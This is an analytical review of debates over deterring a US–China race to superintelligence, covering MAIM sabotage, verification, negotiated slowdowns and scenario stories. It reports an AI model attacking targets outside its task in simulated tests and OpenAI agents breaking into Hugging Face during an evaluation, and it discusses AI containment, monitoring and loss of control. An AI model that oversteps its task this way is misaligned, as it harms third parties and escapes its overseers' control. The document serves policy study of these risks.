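A government can stop a rival's project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China would know. Spies can count chips and datacenters, but satellite photographs don't reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less hardware than American companies used for their best models, and senior officials under both Biden and Trump said it had surprised them. There are also at least a dozen American laboratories to watch, many with several sites.

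Spying on a rival's progress may reveal how the rival achieved it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a bid for dominance and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

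Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, whatever policies governments adopt. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack on bad intelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that follows their advice will already have prepared an attack, which an analyst's mistake could set off. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections as the remedy. Arnold points out that the AI inspectors in the original paper don't exist yet, and might not exist until it is too late.

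### The attacker's choice

A government in China's position gains by attacking if the chance that the American project soon brings dominance, multiplied by the loss this would cause, exceeds what it would lose from the attack and American retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would lose 100 if the United States became dominant and 20 from an attack and the retaliation. It would then gain by attacking whenever it put the chance of dominance above 20%.

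Suppose also that 10 out of every 100 suspicious projects would really lead to dominance. Chinese intelligence picks up an alarming sign, such as a huge order for chips, from 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones. It therefore sees the sign from 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones. After seeing it, China should put the chance of dominance at 31% (8 ÷ 26), so it attacks. It attacks 18 harmless projects and misses 2 dangerous ones.

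Better intelligence would remove most of these errors. If the sign appeared in 95% of dangerous projects and 2% of harmless ones, China would attack about 11 times, about 2 of them needlessly.

Suppose the intelligence is as poor as before, but Washington has promised massive retaliation, which raises the cost of attacking to 40. A 31% chance of dominance no longer justifies an attack, so China never attacks, and an American government that knows this can race without fear. With poor intelligence, then, China launches many needless attacks when the cost of attacking is low, and its threat of sabotage does not deter a race when the cost is high.

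Errors also make the threat a weaker deterrent. In the first version of the example, an American project has an 80% chance of being attacked if it races and still has a 20% chance if it holds back. If Chinese spies could not tell the difference, holding back would not make an attack less likely, and the threat would give Washington no reason to stop.

Arnold adds that a government that waits for better information may wait too long. Suppose that within a month China will learn for certain whether the project is dangerous, unless the project succeeds first. China loses 20 if it attacks today. If it waits and still has time to act, it loses about 6 on average, because it will attack only in the 31% of cases where the danger is real. If it waits and runs out of time, it loses about 31 on average. China should therefore wait unless it thinks the chance of running out of time is above 56%.

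The risk of a hasty attack therefore depends heavily on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that it might take only days or weeks. In that case, even a cautious government might attack on weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would usually leave time to wait.

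### Where is the red line?

Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan's main flaw is the lack of a usable red line. AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney, who both work on AI policy, call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They also doubt that states will treat AI advances as attacks at all.

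A line drawn earlier, at models that can automate research, would also be hard to apply. Training a model to write better software makes it better at AI research too. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a finished model by giving it better tools.

Abecassis also finds the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't tie that threat to a red line it needs inspections to monitor. He thinks threatening other targets, including ones unrelated to AI, might solve this, but he calls the approach unprecedented and says states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

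In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja note that the United States has threatened nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks only vaguely, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. A small act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had crossed a line. States could start with spying, then use inspections to set earlier and more precise limits.

The power grid is a poor comparison, because everyone notices a blackout, but people outside a company may not notice that AI has taken over its research. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of the debate, gives a better example. NATO countries have no exact rule for when they will shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. Deterrence can therefore work without a precise line. The circularity remains, though, because until inspections begin, the threat still depends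 on what spies can see.

### Can sabotage do lasting damage?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that if an enemy destroys a datacenter, its developers can rebuild it, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Developers might also move it underground. Abecassis argues that sabotaging a training run does even less lasting harm, because developers watch a model's performance closely and can return to an earlier saved copy. He says that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two countries often sabotage each other, and AI progress slows on both sides but never stops, though he admits that the sample is small.

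Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers who responded first, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could physically strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

In that response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether even effective sabotage would deter a government from racing. A government loses its AI project whether it stops the project itself or an enemy destroys it. If racing can end no worse than stopping, the government might as well race.

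Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are easy to damage now, and that protecting datacenters, secrets and the chip supply would take money and time away from the race. They add that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence, because it forces a determined rival to slow down and reveal its intentions.

A delay is worth something. If the United States is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, China catches up, unless the Americans do the same damage in return. But a country would attack only if it expected to gain enough to justify the risk. In the example, if an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, China would gain about 15 on average (31% × 50% × 100). This is less than the cost of 20, so it would not attack.

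The RAND objection is harder to answer. To deter a country that badly wants superintelligence, the threatened attack has to harm it more than losing the project would, and Abecassis thinks this would require strikes on targets unrelated to AI. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action fail, from punishment, which harms the country even if the action succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. In his view, MAIM is too weak as denial and would have to rely on punishment.

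AI projects may also become less vulnerable to sabotage over time. A reader of Delaney's review noted that if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size much more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to work for only some years, so this weakens their case mainly if negotiations over inspections drag on.

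### What AI hackers changed in 2026

By late 2026 AI had become good enough at hacking to affect this dispute. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), it attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or parts that the victim then installs, so it can reach a datacenter with no internet connection.

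Such models make hacking skill less scarce, which helps saboteurs. But a simulated attack is much easier than damaging a guarded datacenter or spoiling a training run without anyone noticing. Defenders can also use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) list cyber offence against cyber defence as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape. The evidence from 2026 does not show which side will gain more.

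AI may help defenders most in the case that matters to MAIM, when a country that is behind considers sabotaging the leader. That country has the strongest motive for sabotage, but it would have to break into a project guarded by better AI than its own, so its chances would tend to fall as the leader pulled ahead. Power companies and suppliers might remain easier targets, because they may not have the leader's best models to protect them.

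AI hackers also make it harder to know who is responsible for an attack. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to METR's investigation in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had broken into a Chinese datacenter during a crisis, Beijing might have spent those four days believing that Washington had begun its sabotage.

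Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a victim would punish for an attack by a swarm of AIs with no clear operator. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could trace an attack. But the victim still has to decide how to respond, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

### Nuclear deterrence and the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. The victim could recognise an attack, see it coming and tell who had launched it. Its own weapons would survive and reach their targets. States could keep control of their weapons, and both sides understood all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the first three features and the last, and are unsure about the others.

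Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions were often not fully met. Since MAIM works by stopping a project early, it doesn't need weapons that survive an attack. This answers many of the listed objections.

It does not deal with Mazarr's objection that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other with near paranoia. Arnold describes how this could lead to war. A government that expects an attack on its own project may attack its rival's first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

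In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, racing countries deploy early however large the shared disaster might be. In the paper's formula for the nuclear case, by contrast, the damage from a failed first strike can deter a country from attacking. A country strikes first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the strike itself.

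With invented values of π = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If *D* doubles, the prize must be worth more than 2,020, so fear of the damage holds the country back. In the race for AGI, *D* does not affect the calculation. The threat of sabotage would give a racing country a separate reason to hold back, since racing would provoke an attack that the country could avoid by waiting.

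Whether attacks would lead to war also depends on how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. A missile strike would be even more dangerous, because China's long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a missile in flight toward a datacenter carried a nuclear or conventional warhead.

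Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the bid for superintelligence, which a rival could reasonably regard as an act of war. They say that Rehman and colleagues, who called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", mistake self-defence for aggression. They also think that escalating in steps would give the other side chances to back down.

Their argument is inconsistent. They use the American threat of nuclear retaliation to show that vague threats work. If that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter China from an open cyberattack on an American datacenter. Hidden sabotage would avoid this problem, but it is also the most likely to cause only a delay.

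Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

His figures also imply a chance of about 17% that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down (70% × 60% × 40%). That would not always mean war, because the Americans might carry on in hidden datacenters. But on these figures, the threat would lead to an unresolved confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works. The estimates are personal judgments. One reader would raise the 70% to 90%, while another thought it too high, doubting that China's leaders would be certain enough of losing power to risk a war over it.

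### What the formal models add

Game theorists have also studied this competition, mostly without considering sabotage. RAND built a model in which each country decides whether to speed up its work on AGI, weighing the benefit of being first against the dangers. According to RAND's newsletter, the two could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, with each racing for fear of the other.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing that depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and uncertainty about the technology. If the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning, and the loser may remain safe, a country may choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Neither model can show whether sabotage would work, because the countries choose only how fast to develop AI.

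*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) does include an attack. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and signals that it would not abuse it. The other doesn't know whether to believe the signal, and chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the first state is certain to gain the advantage, and the uncertainty is about that state's intentions. With the invented losses used above, China would hold back only if it were more than 80% sure of American restraint. It would be hard for Washington to create that much confidence with a promise like the one Aschenbrenner wants it to make.

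*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a condition under which an agreement not to race would hold. In its model, cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth at most 1.5, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. A state then gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning exceeds 74%, since 90% × 74% × 1.5 is about 1. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would fall to about 56%. Sabotage could support such an agreement by making a secret project less likely to win. The threshold depends heavily on how much more a government values dominance than its present position, which is very hard for outsiders to measure.

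*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. That depends on whether China can see that the United States is racing. If it can, and an attack would be worthwhile, there is a simple equilibrium in which China would attack a racer, so the United States doesn't race. If it can't, the equilibrium is worse. Either the United States races and China attacks, or both choose at random and some Chinese attacks hit projects that posed no threat.

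### What would have to change

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in datacenters. Chip factories and giant datacenters are far easier to observe than automated research, and a rival would have years to respond instead of weeks. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

An early line also makes the threat less believable. A single new chip factory might have only a 2% chance of leading to dominance soon, and by the rule in the example China would attack it only if the chance were above 20%. Each state would have to persuade the other that it would enforce the line anyway, which would be easier if both had signed an agreement to do so.

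RAND researchers prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China gather better intelligence, keep up with each other, protect their societies against misuse of AI and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would hide, scatter and harden its AI systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes AI systems that can survive an attack.

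Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, leaving large datacenters exposed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate. If he is right, there is little reason to attack, and hardening does no harm. But if one country can suddenly pull far ahead, hiding and hardening its projects would leave its rival knowing less and with only the most violent means of stopping it.

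Governments therefore have to choose some policies before they know who is right. Delaney recommends that people who want MAIM to work support remote datacenters and only moderate security, and that those who would rather the United States raced support hardened datacenters and a promise of severe retaliation. He thinks some measures make sense in either case, including more research on alignment and verification, the latter of which would let the two governments enforce a slowdown if they ever agreed to one.

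## Plan A (2026): a negotiated slowdown

In *AI 2027*, China asks the United States for restraint more than once, without success. Fifteen months later, most of the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which an American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Scott Alexander wrote some passages, but he and the team left his name off, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely. His introduction on Astral Codex Ten explains the deal at length, and he clearly wants the deal to succeed.

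According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, the main text is 90 pages long, and more than a dozen supplements cover topics such as hidden AI projects and economic growth. The AI Futures Project presents the governments' actions as recommendations and the effects of those actions as predictions. The team chose a story because it believes most AI policies turn out not to work when someone tries to write a believable account of their success.

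### From the 2028 election to 2040

The stages after 2028 appear in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan.

| Date | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and stop training new models, but people go on using existing ones |
| 2030 | Most countries join a Consortium that oversees AI; without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived this year |
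| 2030–35 | AI improves in steps, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | The limit stays there while researchers work on alignment |
| 2040 | AIs take control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The 2028 candidates choose among five plans, according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI. Plan A is the verified slowdown. Plan B is an American-led coalition against China, and Plan C uses the American lead to work on safety under strong regulation. Plan D is a lightly regulated race, and Plan S is a worldwide moratorium. Aschenbrenner's proposal is closest to Plan B, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has something in common with Plan C.

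In the story, a series of AI shocks convinces Washington that it has lost control of events. Analysts still insist that China would overtake the United States if the Americans slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. Beijing also fears that AI is moving too fast, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

The deal starts crudely, with each country declaring its compute and everybody stopping new training runs, according to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. Datacenters may still run finished models for customers (inference). After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, but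 only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

Publishing the algorithms removes much of what the US and China fight over in the earlier scenarios. Aschenbrenner wanted to guard them because he thought China would steal them and catch up. Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up legally. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as arms control that lets each country take the time it needs to make AI safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

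### Who checks what

Inspectors have to confirm that the datacenters they know about do only permitted work and that nobody is running others in secret.

Plan A would control AI chips at their source, because only a few companies design advanced ones, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories make them, such as those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC. Both governments would send auditors to the factories and limit sales to licensed buyers. They would look for existing chips by searching for datacenters that use as much electricity as a city, and trace the rest through sales records. Astral Codex Ten calls controlling the supply easy, but TSMC makes its best chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, so even deciding who admits the Chinese auditors would be delicate.

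The chips then go to licensed datacenters called whitesites, which the other country's auditors can enter. Monitoring devices show each government what the other's chips are doing. Alexander estimates that engineers need one or two years to get this technology ready, and he has recommended grants for groups working on it. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, surveys this work in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and agrees that the tools aren't ready. He thinks a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting datacenters down and relying on satellites and human inspectors until the tools were ready.

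Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement in which a country that cheats can lose its compute. The United States puts nearly all its datacenters in Mongolia, presumably because Chinese forces could easily reach them there, and American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. China is exposed in the same way.

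The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. One of the main doubts about MAIM is whether sabotage would do enough damage. Plan A removes that doubt because both governments install the off-switch by agreement and can test it beforehand.

### A case of suspected cheating

Suppose that in 2033 Beijing suspects an American company of secretly training a model above the ceiling.

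If the work is going on in a whitesite, Chinese auditors can begin with the monitoring records. The company has published its methods, so the auditors can have it repeat a sample of the work it declared and compare the results. If they match, the matter is probably over. If they don't, and Washington refuses to stop the company, Beijing can withhold the "continue" messages, which stops the chips without killing anyone. If the Americans have found a way around the lock, China can still destroy the datacenters without attacking American soil. Washington would presumably shut off China's chips in return, so both countries would have a strong reason to settle quickly.

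If Beijing suspects a hidden datacenter, it can shut off only the declared chips, because hidden ones run without messages from China. Washington would probably answer in kind, so China would be giving up its own AI to punish a project whose existence it can't prove. That loss grows every year. By 2035, according to ITmedia, AI does about 85% of the work in the economy, and no government would shut that down over a few thousand missing chips. The punishment therefore works better against large violations in known buildings than against small hidden ones.

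Somebody also has to decide whether the sample matched, and whether missing chips broke or were deliberately removed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, welcomes the openness about research but objects that the plan has no real decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how the governments would see each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's, but it covers little else. The Baruch Plan failed over voting power on questions like these.

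### Why it takes eleven years

Plan A argues for slowing AI progress enough for alignment research to keep up, but also argues that a very long pause would be dangerous. Arms agreements weaken over time. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's computers, inspectors won't be able to find every machine that could be used.

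Hidden chips set another time limit. Plan A estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need a decade or more. A rough calculation shows that this estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the legal stock grows 2.25 times a year, as Dean projected for the years to 2027, a fixed hidden stock shrinks from 1.5% of the total to less than 0.03% in five years. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the hidden chips can do 243 times as much work after five years, which is over three times what the whole original stock could do at the start. With a yearly gain of only 1.3 times, they can do less than 6% of what that stock could.

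For this reason, Plan A tries to hold back algorithmic progress and get most of its gains from building more chips. Full transparency makes that harder, because a secret project can read everything the companies publish. Plan A accepts this and calls for regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as those that work only at a very large scale.

Even with the slowdown, economies in the scenario grow by 100% a year or more, and the US government pays every citizen a share of the income from AI. Growth at that speed could start another arms race. In Astral Codex Ten's example, if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years. The two countries therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both of them monitor. In *AI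 2027*, special economic zones were instead places where the normal rules did not apply.

From the mid-2030s, AIs at the level of top human experts do most of the alignment research. *Plan A* doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy. They run in guarded datacenters with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, whereas the thieves in *AI 2027* needed less than two hours. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles only around 2040, once researchers are very confident in the AIs' goals, and human leaders keep making ordinary policy. *AI 2027* also ends with AIs that enforce peace, but there the governments hand over power within months, on the advice of the AIs themselves.

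### Would either side sign?

Alexander says the team spent more time on China's consent than on almost anything else. Washington's consent is harder to explain, and in the scenario it comes from American leaders being wise. Plan A argues for it on the grounds that the winner of a race probably wouldn't have much of a lead or slow down by itself, and that people would probably lose control of the AIs they build.

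An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last belief. Suppose each country values winning at 100, a tie at 60 and any other result at 0, and the United States would win 65% of races and China 35%. China would sign an agreement that guarantees a tie, but the United States wouldn't. If there is also a 30% chance that nobody keeps control of the AI, the chances of winning fall to about 45% and 25%, and both countries prefer the tie. A president like the one in *AI 2027*, whose AI company promises that its systems are obedient, would refuse to sign.

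Many critics reject the plan's premise. thezvi reports that the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to prepare for it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what happens under the plan if AI's self-improvement stalls. Alexander says that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the question hardly matters. But it would still matter, because a ceiling on harmless AI would deprive people of the benefits of better models.

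Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, doubted the plan's politics because he thought it assumes that by 2028 American leaders will share the AI safety community's outlook, in which AI policy and rivalry with China are inseparable. He also noted that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of the plan's scenarios, although he sees strong political motives for doing so. Kokotajlo expects the companies to dislike the transparency rules, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, which relays his remarks to the Washington Post. He hopes ideas like Plan A will already be in circulation when a president one day panics about AI.

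### Hidden projects and a collapse of the deal

Some people who share the AI Futures Project's fears think the plan allows too much. In the discussion of its announcement, one participant argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. He would let only people with security clearances see advanced AI research, and have Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know any such algorithm and could run it in secret. A project member answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to limit the harm.

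A variant from the same discussion, "Plan A*", would restrict the supply of chips and accept some progress in algorithms. Its proposer thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But hidden chips would matter more if there were few legal ones. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would equal 0.1% of a legal stock of 100 million, but 100% of a legal stock of 100,000.

Plan A also addresses hidden projects by giving inspectors more than one chance to find them. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that the deal becomes more stable once lie detectors work well on people, because anyone who refuses to prove that they aren't cheating then needs an excuse. But the deal has to survive without them until then. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), posted the day after the release, lists hidden projects among the subjects that need more research. Team members had different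 intuitions about them while writing the plan.

Forethought worries about what happens if the deal collapses. While the plan holds algorithms back, the world keeps building chips, and these become "dry tinder". A government that broke away could use them to start a much faster intelligence explosion than would have happened without a deal. If a collapse brings a 90% risk of disaster, a deal that holds brings none, and the risk without a deal is 10%, then signing reduces the risk only when the chance of collapse is below 11%. If the risk without a deal is 99%, almost any deal is worth signing. ITmedia reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%. At 30%, signing reduces the risk as long as the chance of collapse is below 33%. The authors also count a permanent dictatorship as a disaster, which strengthens their case.

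Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to destroy computing power before anyone can use it. It has to work in a crisis, against a government that may have spent years looking for a way around it.

### Who ends up with the power?

Plan A presents its slowdown as a defence against concentrated power, since it spreads AI over many companies and puts datacenters in other countries. Some readers thought it would concentrate power instead, and called its tracking of chips a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that technology companies tend to describe ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. The plan tracks advanced AI chips, which few people own, and the United States already restricts their sale.

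That addresses the worry about private citizens better than the one about states. Other countries join the Consortium as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They receive datacenters, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but the US and China decide how capable anyone's AI may be. An Indian or French government that distrusted both would have no vote on that limit and no off-switch of its own.

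## How the stories change when AGI comes later

*Plan A* delays superintelligence by treaty. AGI could also come late without any agreement, because the research proves harder than expected or because something cuts off the supply of chips. By early 2026 even *AI 2027*'s lead authors had moved their median dates for AGI to 2030 or later. Writers who have considered a later date disagree about how it would affect the two countries. In some of their scenarios the rivalry becomes less urgent. In others China catches up, or a war over Taiwan starts before AGI arrives.

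### A war that stops the chips

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, posted online in April 2025, keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* and changes the politics. Its author doesn't think it the most likely course of events, and admits that the title is partly a joke because much of the story is horrific.

A trade war grows into a depression, many AI companies fail, and by early 2026 the United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. OpenBrain grows slowly, but China, which relies on old and smuggled chips, still can't keep up. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than planned. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from the island. Engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their plant to keep it out of Chinese hands. The United States and China then start building replacements, which will take more than four years.

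Four years is a reasonable guess. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, with its own engineers and usual suppliers. A country that had lost its engineers and suppliers would probably need longer.

After the invasion, neither side can train a model more than about ten times larger than its current best. DeepCent still builds A1, an AI slightly better than its top human researcher, but thousands of copies think so much alike that together they contribute only as much as about ten very fast colleagues. Research speeds up threefold and stays there. Chinese spies take nearly everything of value from the American companies, and this time nobody retaliates, because the Chinese market is closed to American firms anyway and the theft doesn't seem to threaten anything. At the end of 2027 China releases A1 as a commercial product, and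 the world gradually enters an AI winter, a period when progress and funding dry up.

In this story the confrontation causes the delay. China attacks because it is losing the race for compute, the same motive the hawks have in *AI 2027*. Tensions ease only once nobody can reach superintelligence soon.

### Would the war leave China with more compute?

The story stops in December 2027. The *AI 2027* team had invited readers to write alternative scenarios, and in the discussion under this one, a team member ranked it first so far but wanted to know what happens in 2028 and 2029. Another reader had already tried to work that out. He assumed that the United States would make no chips after losing Taiwan while China kept producing them at a steady rate, and concluded that China could end up with more compute, though he called the assumption oversimplified. He also asked ChatGPT, which predicted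 that the two countries would add chips at similar rates, with a 5–15% chance that China would have at least twice as much compute as the United States.

A rough calculation with the compute shares in *AI 2027* shows what his argument requires. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 12 when the Taiwanese plants are lost. In *AI 2027*, Huawei's output in the year to mid-2026 is worth about a quarter of China's stock, or 3 units. If China adds that much each year for four years and the United States adds nothing, the gap shrinks from almost six to one to about three to one (70 against 24). To catch up in that time, China would have to make nearly five times as many chips a year.

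The leading projects are much closer in compute than the two countries are. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only about 20 of the 70 American units of compute, while Beijing pools China's chips. With 24 pooled units, DeepCent would be ahead unless Washington forced American companies to merge their compute.

The reader also worried about safety. He expected both projects to reach similar, badly aligned models by 2030 or earlier, and thought neither could risk a pause. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans make up for their pause by taking other companies' chips. After a war over Taiwan, there might be too few chips for that.

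China might also gain from the economic damage. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, asks whether China could burst the American AI bubble by taking control of Taiwan and waging economic warfare, while its industry became the world's best by 2030. A crash would do the most harm where AI development depends on private investors, though a blockade would also reduce Chinese exports.

### Late arrival and slow takeoff

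The date of AGI determines what each country has when the contest over superintelligence begins. How much the countries can change after that depends on the speed of takeoff. Takeoff is the stretch from AI that automates its own development to superintelligence. The date and the speed can vary independently, so AGI could come in 2035 and lead to superintelligence within weeks, or come in 2027 and take ten years to get there.

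*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) includes both speeds, with the same starting date. Its author, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it on three Sundays. The story follows a single timeline until January 2033, when AI takes over all coding at the leading companies.

In the fast branch, an American company has superintelligence by the end of that summer. Chinese spies know its algorithms, but China can't quickly steal the weights or repeat the training run, which took more than six months and used huge amounts of user data. There is no time for a war, and the company loses control of its AI.

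In the slow branch, superintelligence takes until June 2035. China has five times as many robots as the United States and uses them to build chip plants and collect data. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to keep people in charge of military AI and to ban some uses in biology and chemistry. Both cheat, and each knows from its spies that the other is cheating. By late 2034, Washington expects to lose and sabotages Chinese companies less covertly. China finds out, strikes back and blockades Taiwan, which cuts the flow of new AI chips to the United States by 40%, even though much of the production has moved there. China gets superintelligence first and builds defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

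Hendrycks and colleagues mostly discuss sabotage as something China might do to an American project. In this scenario, the Americans carry out the sabotage because they are falling behind.

romeo doesn't claim that China is any better at keeping AI under control. A fast takeoff favours the United States because it starts with more compute, and it makes control harder because everything happens so quickly. A slow one gives China time to catch up and gives researchers time to work on alignment.

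The AI Futures Project expects its story about several AIs competing for control to unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035 as in 2027, because the outcome depends more on takeoff speed than on the date. That is plausible for the AIs' behaviour, but by romeo's own figures the date matters a lot for the balance between the two countries. In his story, the West produces ten times as much AI computing power a year as China in 2025 and twice as much in 2031, so the ratio falls by about 24% a year. This table extends that trend, leaving out any help that AI itself gives to chipmakers.

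| AI automates coding in | Chip output after a three-month takeoff | Chip output after a three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | West makes 5.5 times as much | West makes 2.6 times as much |
| 2033 | West makes 1.1 times as much | China makes 1.9 times as much |

The American lead in installed chips would last longer than the lead in new ones. The trend is also a guess. After talking to experts, romeo decided that his dates for Chinese chipmaking were on the early side, with about a 30% chance that China would meet or beat them.

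### War over weaker AI

A war over AI could come early even if AGI comes late. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set their arms-race scenario entirely in the 2020s, before superhuman AI exists. It begins much like *AI 2027*, with a secret American project, a pooled Chinese one and a theft of model weights in 2027. In February 2028, an American cyberattack cuts most of the power to the Chinese site and sets the project back a month.

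Projections then suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. China's president fears that the United States could use it to intercept Chinese missiles or disable them before launch. In July 2028 he offers a pause in military AI, tied to China's conduct in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because it couldn't check that China was complying.
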